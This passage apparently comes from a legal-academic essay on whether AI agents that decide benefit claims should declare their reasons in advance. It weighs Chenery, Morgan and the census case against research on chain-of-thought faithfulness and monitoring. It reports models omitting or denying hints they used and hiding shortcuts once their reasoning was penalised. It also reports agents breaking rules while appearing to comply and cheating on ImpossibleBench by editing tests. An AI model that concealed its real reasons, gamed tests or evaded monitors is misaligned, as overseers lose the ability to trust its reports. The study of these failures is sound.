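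There is also reason to doubt that agencies would win many more cases if judges relaxed the Chenery rule. *Deference Realities* (2026) finds no consistent link between how often agencies won in court and which doctrine of judicial deference was in force at the time. Deference is a separate matter from the Chenery rule, so this evidence is indirect.

For individual claims, the clearest evidence of delay again comes from veterans' appeals. In the ten years to 1990, before the new court's rulings took effect, appeals within the department never averaged more than 499 days. By 2016 they averaged 1,698 days. Ridgway and Ames blame the court, and the timing is consistent with that, although the average appeal in 2016 also raised more than twice as many separate issues as one in the early 1960s.

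Each administrative judge at Social Security has to issue between 500 and 700 decisions a year. To make writing reasons less work, the agency has used a software template since 2006. It supplies standard wording, into which the judges and their staff insert the reasons for the particular case. Bourns and Sheffner report that 98 per cent of decisions use the template. The courts were still sending back about 45 per cent of the cases they reviewed, though this was the agency's best record since the late 1990s.

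### When a new decision takes seconds

Having an AI agent write reasons takes less work than using any template, which weakens some of the objections. Murphy's case for admitting late reasons depends partly on sparing agencies needless work. If the benefits office now wants to rely on the unreported move, its agent can make a new decision on that ground with almost no work for the office, so there is less need to let the office's lawyers add that ground to the old decision.

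Courts could also apply the exception for harmless errors with more confidence. A judge has to guess what a human agency would have done without its mistake. If the agent is an AI, the office could correct the mistake, give the agent the same file a hundred times and count the suspensions, provided it had kept the same model version and instructions.

But the work of reconsidering a decision is also part of what makes a remand effective. Walker and Saywell point out that remands add to an agency's workload in the short term, which gives it a strong incentive to decide correctly the first time. Suppose the benefits office keeps counting one-off back payments as income, which the rules forbid, and a tribunal sends back 100 suspensions a year for this reason. If each takes a caseworker three hours to redo, the office loses 300 hours a year. Spending 200 hours teaching caseworkers to recognise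 back payments would save more time than it took within the first year.

Now suppose that an agent redoes the cases and a member of staff spends one minute starting each one. The office loses less than two hours a year. If a programmer would need 40 hours to correct how the agent reads payslips, the office saves time by leaving the error in place, restoring the payments of the 100 people who won and doing the same next year, while claimants who never appeal keep losing money.

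If the office did correct its agent, the correction would apply to every later case at once. By contrast, Ridgway and Ames think the veterans' board needed months to inform its attorneys and judges of one important ruling. A remand could therefore do more good when software decides cases than when people do, but the office would need some other reason to correct the agent, such as having to compensate everyone whose payment it wrongly stopped.

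An agent's ability to redecide a case within minutes hurts a claimant most when the office has other grounds in reserve. Suppose the tribunal takes six months to hear an appeal. In June it rejects the income ground, and within the hour the agent declares that the claimant failed to report a move and suspends the payment again. This complies with the rule because it is a new decision and the agent declared its reason beforehand. In December the tribunal finds that the claimant did report the move, and that evening the agent suspends the payment a third time over an unsigned form. The claimant has gone a year with hardly any money, while the office has done a few minutes' work. When officials redo a case by hand, repeated remands burden both sides, but here the burden falls almost entirely on the claimant. The office could even copy the agencies that Revesz describes, by withdrawing each suspension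 shortly before the hearing and replacing it with another, so that the tribunal never ruled.

Much of what veterans gained from remand was time to add evidence, and faster decisions would also take that away. An agent that decides again within the hour would use the same file, because the claimant would not yet have sent in any payslips. A tribunal could order the office to wait 30 days for the claimant's evidence before deciding again. It could also require the office to declare all its grounds at the start, so that it couldn't produce them one at a time.

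Requiring an agent to declare all its reasons at the start would encourage defensive paperwork. Effort limits how much people write, but an agent could add ten extra grounds and twenty pages of explanation to every payment suspension for very little money, and somebody would have to read them. If an office suspends 1,000 payments a week and a reviewer spends two minutes on each one-sentence declaration, the reading takes about 33 hours. At twenty pages each and two minutes a page, it takes about 667 hours, a full week's work for about 17 people.

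## Stated reasons, operative reasons and pretext

A reason is operative if the action would have been different without it. To test this, a reviewer can remove the reason, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the action changes. A declaration meets the governing condition only if it gives an operative reason, so checking that condition requires some version of this test.

### Changing the file

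In the benefits case, the file contains an income of 1,450, which is over the limit, and an unreported move, but the agent declares only the income as its reason. To check whether it relied on the income alone, the office could give the agent the same file with an income of 1,100, or with the move removed. Four agents that treat these facts differently would all suspend the payment on the original file, but their decisions on the two altered files together would distinguish them.

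| File | Only income matters | Only the move matters | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,450, unreported move | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends |
| 1,100, unreported move | Pays | Suspends | Suspends | Pays |
| 1,450, no move | Suspends | Pays | Suspends | Pays |
| 1,100, no move | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The simple test works for the agents that respond to a single fact but fails for the agent that treats either fact as enough. If the office lowers the income, that agent still suspends because of the move, and if the office deletes the move, it still suspends because of the income. Taken literally, the test would show that neither fact was operative, even though the agent pays when both are gone. So the office has to remove facts together as well as one at a time. With ten facts in the file, testing every combination takes 1,024 versions of the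 file.

The agent that needs both facts causes a different problem. Its income declaration passes the removal test, since lowering the income restores the payment, but it omits the other necessary fact. In *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, Eidelson illustrates this by imagining refusing to visit an elderly relative in a nursing home while carrying a contagious disease. The risk of infection is a genuine reason to stay away, but Eidelson cares far more about watching television and would have gone if the cable had been out. Citing only the infection would therefore mislead the relative. Eidelson concludes that a stated reason should be one the decision-maker regards as sufficient without any undisclosed ones.

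To apply that standard, the office would leave the declared income in place and delete the move. The agent that needs both facts would then pay, which shows that its declaration was misleading. The agent for which either fact is enough would still suspend the payment, so its declaration is fair by Eidelson's standard. But a claimant who proves that the income was really 1,100 might still think the declaration unfair, because correcting the income would not have saved the payment. Of the four agents, only the one that looks at income alone would satisfy both Eidelson's standard and the claimant.

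Not everything that would have changed the result is a missing reason. Eidelson would also have made the visit if the relative had been in greater need, but a listener wouldn't expect to hear that she wasn't. Similarly, the agent might have continued the payment if the claimant had held a hardship exemption, but nobody would call the declaration misleading for not mentioning that the claimant had none.

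### Why courts rarely look behind a stated reason

Nobody can repeat a human official's decision with an altered file to see whether the result changes, so a court that wants to know the official's operative reason has to question the official or infer the reason from documents, though American courts mostly do neither.

The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1941 decision in *United States v. Morgan*. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum rates for firms that handled livestock sales at the Kansas City stockyards. The trial court let the firms question him under oath about how he reached his decision, how much of the enormous record he had studied and whom he had consulted. They stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum in their favour by one of his own officials. Justice Frankfurter upheld the Secretary's order and wrote that he "should never have been subjected to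 this examination". Frankfurter reasoned that examining a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that officials making similar decisions were entitled to the same respect. He assumed that both were conscientious and able to judge a case fairly.

Frankfurter wrote the first *Chenery* opinion two years later. Together, the two opinions hold an agency to the reason it gave and make it hard to find out whether that reason was the real one. Courts still normally accept an agency's stated reason as true because they assume that officials have done their duty properly. Lawyers call this assumption the presumption of regularity. Courts may look at evidence outside the agency's record after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, according to *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census* (Schwartz and Hayes, 2019).

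There seems to be little reason to extend this presumption to an AI agent. Frankfurter relied on the independence of the executive branch and the conscience of its officials. Rerunning the benefits agent on an altered file threatens neither, and it takes none of a cabinet secretary's time. A deployer that wants a tribunal to take its agent's declarations at face value should have to produce evidence that such declarations are usually accurate. Under *Morgan*, a court might still refuse to let a claimant question the official who wrote the agent's instructions.

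### The census question

The Supreme Court did look behind a stated reason in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, which no census had done since 1950. The Census Bureau had warned him that the question would raise costs and make the data worse. The only reason Ross's memorandum gave for going ahead was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. That reason was plausible, since people who claim that a voting district dilutes a minority's votes usually have to show how many members of that minority are citizens. Ross told Congress that he was "responding solely to" the Justice Department's request.

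The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that this account was materially inaccurate. In findings included in the Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (2019), he traced the decision to Ross's first weeks in office. The Senate confirmed Ross on 27 February 2017, and by 10 March he had asked Earl Comstock, his director of policy, why the census had no citizenship question. On 2 May he emailed Comstock that he was "mystified" that nothing had come of his "months old request". Comstock replied that they needed to get the Justice Department to ask for the question.

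Comstock's contact at the Justice Department ran its immigration review office and had nothing to do with voting rights. He reported that the department's staff did not want to raise the question, and referred Comstock to the Department of Homeland Security, which thought the Justice Department should handle it. Ross eventually took the matter up with the Attorney General, and the Justice Department sent its request in December 2017. Comstock testified that he saw it as his job to find the best rationale for the Secretary, and that he did not need to know Ross's own rationale because it might not be legally valid.

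Furman could not rerun the decision without the request, but the dates provide nearly the same evidence. Ross was already trying to add the question from March to December 2017, when there was no request for him to respond to. He might still have had voting rights in mind before anyone wrote a letter about them, but the Supreme Court found "no hint" of that in the evidence from his early weeks in office.

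Most of this would have stayed hidden under the normal rules. In June 2018, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a memorandum to the record. In it he admitted that he had begun considering the question soon after his appointment, and that he and his staff had asked whether the Justice Department would request its inclusion. Furman then ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the challengers to seek evidence outside it, but the Supreme Court blocked them from deposing Ross. Furman found that the voting-rights reason was a pretext. The challengers alleged that it was a pretext for discrimination, but he could not find that on the evidence he had.

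Chief Justice Roberts wrote the Supreme Court's opinion with two different majorities. Four conservative justices joined him in holding that the evidence before Ross could support the decision, and the four liberal justices joined him in holding that Ross had not given his real reason. Howe's *Opinion analysis* quotes Roberts's conclusion that the evidence "tells a story that does not match the explanation". Roberts wrote that if courts accepted contrived reasons, judicial review would be an "empty ritual", a phrase that The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) also reports.

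The Court never established Ross's real reason. It only had to show that the stated reason could not explain the decision. It did not hold that the question itself was unlawful, and it returned the case to the Department of Commerce, which was free to try again with a genuine reason. An agency with more time might have treated the remand as a formality, but the government had told the Court that it needed to finalise the form by the end of June, and on 2 July it abandoned the policy.

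Justice Thomas, joined by two others, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual. He also thought the evidence failed to show that voting rights "did not factor at all" in the decision. By that standard, a stated reason need only have played some part, which is much easier to satisfy than Eidelson's standard. The benefits agent that needs both facts would pass, since income played a part, and so might an agent that gave income almost no weight. Justice Alito would have barred courts from examining Ross's real reasons.

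### Paying the political price

Administrations usually get away with telling the public one thing and the courts another, as The Regulatory Review's *Rejecting Two-Faced Explanations by Agencies* notes. Eidelson argues that the Supreme Court used the DACA and census cases to make this harder, so that an administration would have to face the political consequences of its real choices.

On this reading, the Court disfavours three kinds of explanation. Post hoc explanations come too late for the public to react. Eidelson searched a database of nearly 3,000 US newspapers for the week after Nielsen gave her additional reasons for ending DACA, and found no mention of her memorandum. Buck-passing explanations, like that of her predecessor Duke, present a choice as a legal requirement. Pretextual explanations, like Ross's, replace the real reason with a more acceptable one.

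Eidelson, who was co-counsel for some of the challengers to the end of DACA, thinks the Court's approach may have changed what happened next. President Trump had reportedly hated seeming mean to "defenseless kids". After the Court held that the law did not require ending DACA completely, the administration decided to keep the programme for existing beneficiaries for the time being. Eidelson accepts that the politics might have changed for other reasons.

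Shifting responsibility for decisions is an obvious risk with AI agents. If the rules allow but do not require a benefits office to suspend a payment when income exceeds 1,200, a declaration that "the rules require suspension" conceals that somebody had a choice. The office can then shift responsibility again by telling the claimant that the system made the decision.

Krent (2022), in *The Roberts Court's Review of Administrative Action*, doubts that public accountability explains these cases. In the DACA case, the Court also rejected a claim that the government had acted from a discriminatory motive, partly because it saw nothing irregular in the steps leading up to the decision. Those steps took place out of public view, and the Court made little effort to find out the reasons behind them. Krent thinks the justices were instead rewarding careful internal process. An agency that knows it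 cannot add reasons later has to think before it acts, even if no one outside is watching.

Krent also points out that agencies often act for a mixture of reasons, and that pushing them to be easily understood could make their explanations less thorough and candid. The relative in the nursing home might even have felt better knowing that Eidelson had weighed her disappointment against the infection and the television programme. This is a fair objection to demanding a single reason, but not to Eidelson's rule against citing a reason that was not sufficient by itself.

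Eidelson's argument gives little support for requiring a declaration for each suspended payment. He concedes that most agency decisions attract hardly any public interest, and the press will not report that one claimant's income was 1,450. His argument better supports making the office publish the general instructions it gives its agent, because those affect everyone and voters might care about them. Krent's account applies to small decisions as well, but he assumes that people who have to give reasons make better decisions.

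### Whether having to give reasons disciplines people

People can give false reasons without knowing it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the experimenters asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often cannot observe what caused their choice, so they give a reason that would normally make sense for a choice of that kind.

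The shoppers had nothing at stake and explained their choices only afterwards, but experienced judges can also leave out what influenced them when they write reasons for their decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), a few dozen US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The experiment varied a precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant between judges. The precedent had no detectable effect. The defendant's characteristics changed the rate at which judges upheld the decision by 45 percentage points, yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned those characteristics. Because this applies the counterfactual test to a group, it can't show which individual judges the characteristics influenced. The sample was also small, although the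 difference was very large.

The expectation of having to justify a decision can still improve it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that the effect depends heavily on the details. In one experiment, people read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They gave too much weight to whatever they had read first if they did not expect to justify their verdict, or if they learned that they would have to only after reading the evidence. Those who knew from the start did not show this bias.

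Other experiments in the review help to explain why. People who had committed to a position before they had to defend it mostly looked for ways to support it. People who knew what their audience thought tended to move towards its view. Participants were most self-critical when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience that was well informed and cared how they reached their judgement, but whose views they did not know. Even then, accountability sometimes made people pay more attention to irrelevant information, presumably because they wanted to show that they had considered everything.

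### What declaring first can secure

These experiments support telling human caseworkers early that someone competent will examine their decisions. They give less support to making caseworkers write down their reasons before acting. A rule that required reasons an hour after each suspension could produce the same care, if caseworkers knew about it before opening the file. Writing a reason down too early might even do harm, if the caseworker then defended it against evidence found later in the file.

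Declaring a reason before acting does not prevent pretext. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross put his reason for adding a citizenship question on record about two years before the 2020 census, and the Justice Department's letter requesting the question was older still. He would have complied with a rule that required him to declare his reason before any household received the question. But his emails from 2017 showed that he had decided to add the question long before he had that reason. A harness that checked only whether an agent's declaration came before its action would miss this kind of pretext.

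An early declaration does give reviewers a fixed claim to test. If the benefits agent declares income as its reason before it suspends the payment, a reviewer knows which figure to change in the file and which other facts to delete. If the office could explain the suspension afterwards, it could run the agent on the altered files itself, see what the agent responds to, and choose whichever acceptable reason fitted the results. A prior declaration prevents this, but somebody still has to run the test.

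## Whether a model's written reasoning produces its actions

A language model produces text in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text before it. When the benefits agent is about to suspend a payment, that text includes the claimant's whole file as well as the agent's own sentence, "income of 1,450 exceeds the limit of 1,200". The sentence may lead to the suspension, but the address history in the file can also influence that step directly, even if the agent never mentions it. The reasoning an agent writes before it acts can therefore still be a rationalization.

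Sometimes the model has effectively chosen before it starts to write, so the written reasoning doesn't change what it does, but that reasoning can still be accurate. For example, an agent that reads an income of 1,450 next to a limit of 1,200 hardly needs to work anything out in writing, and its sentence about income can still correctly explain why it acted. Accountability suffers more if the deciding factor never appears in the text, because the declaration then fails the governing condition.

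### How researchers test it

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a question, add a clue that points to one answer, and keep the cases in which the clue changed the model's answer. Then they check whether the reasoning mentions the clue. This is the counterfactual test again, except that the researchers know which fact to remove because they added it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes some clues that Anthropic used. One was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and that the correct answer was A. Another was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured A.

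Researchers can also change a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably did not produce it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) treated an unchanged answer as a sign of post hoc reasoning. By this measure, models became more faithful as they grew to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less faithful beyond that. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this result, which came from a single family of models. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning will give the right answer however that reasoning is changed, so the measure may partly be detecting ability.

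A third test checks whether a simple program can predict the final answer from the numbers a model computes internally before it begins its written reasoning. If it can, the writing probably didn't determine the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites evidence that reasoning models sometimes settle on an answer before producing much of their reasoning. The paper is mainly about models that explain human decisions, but its central warning, that a plausible rationale is weak evidence about where a decision came from, applies here too.

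*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces an agent's decision to call a tool to a compact internal signal that works similarly across different tools and subjects. The surrounding text supplied by the harness makes the model more likely to call a tool, and the content of the request can suppress that tendency. These experiments do not establish whether the choice comes before the reasoning, but they suggest that the wording of the benefits office's own instructions could affect whether its agent acts at all. A declaration about the claimant's income would not include that influence.

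### Hints that models used but did not mention

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains their design, in which sets of similar questions differed in some biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of safety in tool-using agents, these models often mentioned a hint in fewer than 20 per cent of the cases in which they used it.

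Models can also deny the influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although its answer depended on one. A false denial could do more damage in a tribunal than an omission, because if the benefits agent declared that the address history had played no part, the claimant might reasonably drop the point. But a denial is specific enough to check by rerunning the agent on altered files.

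Some researchers think people have read too much into these results. The essay on Turpin's study points out that the study refutes the naive view that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. It remains open how much the reasoning affects the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This claim has some merit, since no account of a decision can list everything that influenced it.

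The defence works less well for declarations, which by Eidelson's standard should give a sufficient reason. In the cases these experiments count, the model's answer depends on the hint, so the considerations it did write down would not have led it to that answer by themselves. Such an incomplete account may be enough for a safety researcher who wants a rough idea of what a model is doing, but it is less useful to a claimant who has to decide which fact to contest.

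### Tasks too hard to do without writing

METR objects that the clues in the hint experiments were too easy. A model can use a clue like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so it doesn't need to mention the clue. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model cannot do the task without it.

To test this, METR collected difficult mathematics questions with whole-number answers, so that a model could not succeed by guessing. It used questions that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so if the model got one right after seeing a clue, it had presumably used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. For one of the harder clues, the model had to solve a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta and then add 4 to the answer.

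The results strongly favoured reading the reasoning. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their steps. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and it was not certain about those. In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 model was given the reasoning without the clue and had to detect whether there had been one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not.

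METR got these results with a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is the sum 7 + 8 × 2. A model that claims to have seen the sum in a dream, and then works through it to reach 23, counts as faithful because it has shown the major steps. METR found that models were not reliably faithful, even when the clue was complex, on the stricter test of whether they mention the clue. A monitor looking for cheating would learn enough from the reasoning in the dream example, but a tribunal needs a true statement of where the answer came from, and the model's statement is false.

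The benefits case is also an easy task. The agent can compare two numbers and notice a change of address without working anything out, so METR's argument gives little reason to expect it to write about everything that affected its decision. The detector was still accurate on easy clues, catching about 99 per cent of them on average. If it did equally well on benefits decisions, an office could use it to choose which files to alter and rerun. If 20 of 1,000 suspensions depended on an undeclared fact, it would flag about 20 correctly and another 37 by mistake, a manageable number to rerun. This estimate is optimistic because METR's detector looked for one known kind of influence, and an office would not know which kind to look for.

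METR tested models from 2025, and newer ones can do much more reasoning without writing it out. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that the hardest problems it could solve this way would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

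*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these tests, concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI also expects them to weaken. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), it reports that better basic training and some design changes improve what models can do without writing, while later stages of training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. METR's argument may still be right about tasks that require writing, but the number of such tasks is falling.

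### From reasoning to tool calls

In most of these experiments a model only answers a question. An agent also has to turn its reasoning into an action, which adds a step where the action can diverge from the reasoning. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) studies agents that can either call a tool or answer directly. Generating the tool call again from the same reasoning does not always produce the same call, because the reasoning leaves the exact call open. For example, a benefits agent that has written "income exceeds the limit, so action is needed" might suspend one payment or close the whole claim. Both actions are consistent with what it wrote, so the declaration needs to be more specific.

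Some declarations do not control a model's actions even when they are specific. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the altered-reasoning test to tasks in which a model first fills in a structured intermediate result and is then supposed to base a verdict on it. In one dataset of chemistry answers, the intermediate result is a set of rubric entries. The researchers changed the intermediate result and checked whether the verdict changed to match. Across eight models and four datasets, it often did not. On one dataset, the larger Qwen models did worse than much smaller models from other families.

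The gap almost disappeared when the models had to pass the intermediate result to an outside tool. On the chemistry task, it fell to 0.02 or less for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, although smaller ones had trouble writing a correct tool call. This is a reason for the benefits office to have the agent enter the income and let ordinary software decide whether 1,450 exceeds 1,200. The agent could still enter the wrong income, but it could not declare one figure and act on another.

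Honest reasoning may also fail to restrain an agent. *Mind the GAP* proposes a signal for cases in which a model names a risk in its reasoning and makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The signal searches for set phrases, so it misses risks described in other words. In a test described in *is gemini 3 scheming in the wild*, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 broke an explicit rule in 80 per cent of runs while its output appeared to comply. In some runs, the model recognised that it might be in a test and still broke the rule. If a model admits the problem in its reasoning, a reviewer at least learns something true and might be able to block the action in time.

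### What happens when reasons carry penalties

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which means scoring a model's attempts at a task and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models often find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests that check their code. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it taking such shortcuts. This could work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs.

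OpenAI trained agents with a penalty whenever their reasoning revealed a shortcut. It found that a little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved. With heavier training, agents kept taking shortcuts but learned to leave the intention out of their reasoning.

Google later did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose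 from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

If shortcuts as a whole rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to about 80, while the number left out rose from about 11 to about 46. A supervisor who counted mentions would therefore have reported progress while the problem was getting worse. The reasoning still revealed about 80 shortcuts, but nobody could have discovered the other 46 by reading it.

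This creates a dilemma for a declaration requirement, because declarations are supposed to have consequences, but attaching consequences to them can stop them from governing the agent's actions. Suppose a tribunal overturns every suspension that the benefits agent bases on an earlier complaint, and the office trains the agent on the rulings. The agent could learn to ignore complaints. It could also learn to keep suspending people who complain while declaring some other reason from the file that the tribunal accepts, such as an unsigned form. Training on the rulings would reward both changes equally.

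Officials face a similar temptation, but in the census case Judge Furman could compare Comstock's surviving emails with the official explanation. An agent trained in this way might leave the old reason out of both its chain of thought and its declaration, and then no document would reveal it.

Accountability may not require the true reason for an action. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers rather than the unobservable processes behind it, so even a post hoc rationale is useful to an auditor. They trained three models on examples that broke ordinary norms of fairness. When the models then faced moral dilemmas, they tended to justify harmful choices by self-interest, and the researchers traced that language to the training data.

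The argument is sound for some purposes. If an office's agent openly justifies suspensions by the money they save, an auditor should object whether or not that reason produced the decision. But the rationales were revealing partly because nobody had penalised them. Nguyen and colleagues also found that general instructions to the model could suppress or bring out the same patterns, and that the retrained models used respectable phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify withholding information. An auditor who relies on a model's stated reasons therefore needs some assurance that nobody has taught it which reasons to give.

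### Keeping declarations out of training

One reply is that a tribunal can judge declarations harshly without teaching the agent which reasons are acceptable, provided that nobody uses the declarations or the rulings to train the model. Google follows a similar policy for chains of thought and cited its accidental run as an example of why. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already suggested that chains of thought might be a fragile source of information, and therefore urged developers to consider how their decisions affect what the reasoning reveals.

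Developers have found the separation hard to maintain. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the scoring process in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and that this was at least its second such accident. A benefits office that buys its model from a developer could not detect such a mistake and would have to rely on the developer to disclose it.

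Even perfect separation may not be enough. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalised only what a model wrote in its final output. The model stopped mentioning the penalised behaviour in its reasoning too, but kept doing it. A declaration is addressed to a reviewer, so it is closer to an output than to private notes. Developers can refrain from scoring a chain of thought, but they routinely train models to produce outputs that people approve of.

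An office can also influence which reasons its agent declares without training a model. It could instruct the agent never to cite complaints. Or it could try two models, find that the tribunal overturns 5 per cent of one's suspensions and 2 per cent of the other's, and keep the second. That model might make better decisions or might only declare more acceptable reasons, and the office couldn't tell which from the tribunal's figures.

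None of this makes concealment inevitable. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier research was inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning less informative. The office's safest course is probably to correct what the agent does and leave its wording alone. If the tribunal finds that complaints influenced a suspension, the office could prepare pairs of files that differ only in whether the claimant has complained, and train the agent to decide both files in each pair the same way. This training would not reward the agent for changing its declared reason.

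The office would have to make those files hard to distinguish from real ones. *why do models task game* applies the counterfactual approach to agents' motives by changing what a model believes about its situation and observing what it does. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploited a flaw in its task depended on its beliefs about oversight and its grader's ability. An agent like that might treat complainants fairly only when a file looked like a test, so the office would also need to compare its decisions on real claims.

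## How often agents do what they declared

A harness can check whether an agent did what it declared without knowing what produced the agent's choice. Agents almost always carry out a single decision they have just stated, but they often drop or rearrange parts of a longer plan. An agent can also do exactly what it declared and still act improperly, because the declared action may itself be improper.

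### One decision at a time

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker against one another. Some players had to write a line stating their decision, such as "fold" or "raise", before they moved. Claude Haiku 4.5 then made a different move in 0.7 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8 per cent.

When Wang instead used a program to find the decision in the models' free prose, the apparent mismatch rose to between 22 and 26 per cent. Most of the increase came from the program misreading the prose. A model that writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" has mentioned two moves, and the program often picked the wrong one. A benefits office that searched its agent's prose this way would see many departures that never happened, which is a good reason to make the agent state its decision in a fixed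 format.

The gap between the models' reasoning and their decisions was larger. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42 per cent and worked out that it needed about 17 per cent to break even. It restated a rule to raise if its chance was more than five points above that figure, but then declared a more cautious move. Haiku broke its stated rule like this in 218 of 1,928 decisions. A benefits agent could similarly write down a limit of 1,200 and an income of 1,250, declare that the payment should continue because the excess is small, and continue it. Its action would match the decision it declared but break the rule it declared.

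### Checking a label against the files

EPISTEME applies this kind of check to shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. It requires the agent to declare one of seven types and give a reason of at least 20 characters, and it records up to three kinds of finding after each command. A contradiction means that the changes to the files prove the declared type false. A warning means that the command looks suspicious, for example because it contains an instruction to delete something, but its effects have not disproved the type. The third kind of finding is a change to a file that the operator has marked as protected, which is recorded whatever type the agent declared.

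The command that turned line 22 of a test file into a comment produces all three findings. In Bobadilla and colleagues' example, the agent labels the command as an experiment to test a hypothesis, which counts as read-only, but the command changes the test file. The harness can establish that the label was false without knowing why the agent edited the test. If the agent had honestly labelled the command as a lasting change, the label would match the edit, but the harness would still report the change to a protected file.

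The check has a large gap because agents can also edit files through a separate tool, for which the model gives a reason but no type. The harness labels every such edit as a change, so the agent declares no type that the effects could contradict. In the experiment that follows, the agents made 1,989 edits with this tool and labelled only 137 shell commands as changing anything.

### Cheating that the agents declared

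The experiment used programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). *ImpossibleBench* takes ordinary tasks and alters their tests to conflict with the written description. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the altered test requires it to reject 7. A correct function fails that test, so an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a line that gives the wrong answer for 7. The agent should report the faulty test instead. In half of the tasks one test requires a wrong value, and in the other half two tests require different values for the same input.

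Bobadilla and colleagues gave 206 of these tasks to each of two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3. EPISTEME recorded its findings but did not show them to the agents or act on them. Server errors and timeouts ended 12 of the 412 runs early. In the other 400, the agents cheated 49 times, 16 by changing the tests and 33 by tailoring their code to the faulty test.

| Model | Completed runs | Runs with cheating | Cheat stated in a reason | Label contradicted |
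|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 30 | 2 |
| Both | 400 | 49 | 44 | 3 |

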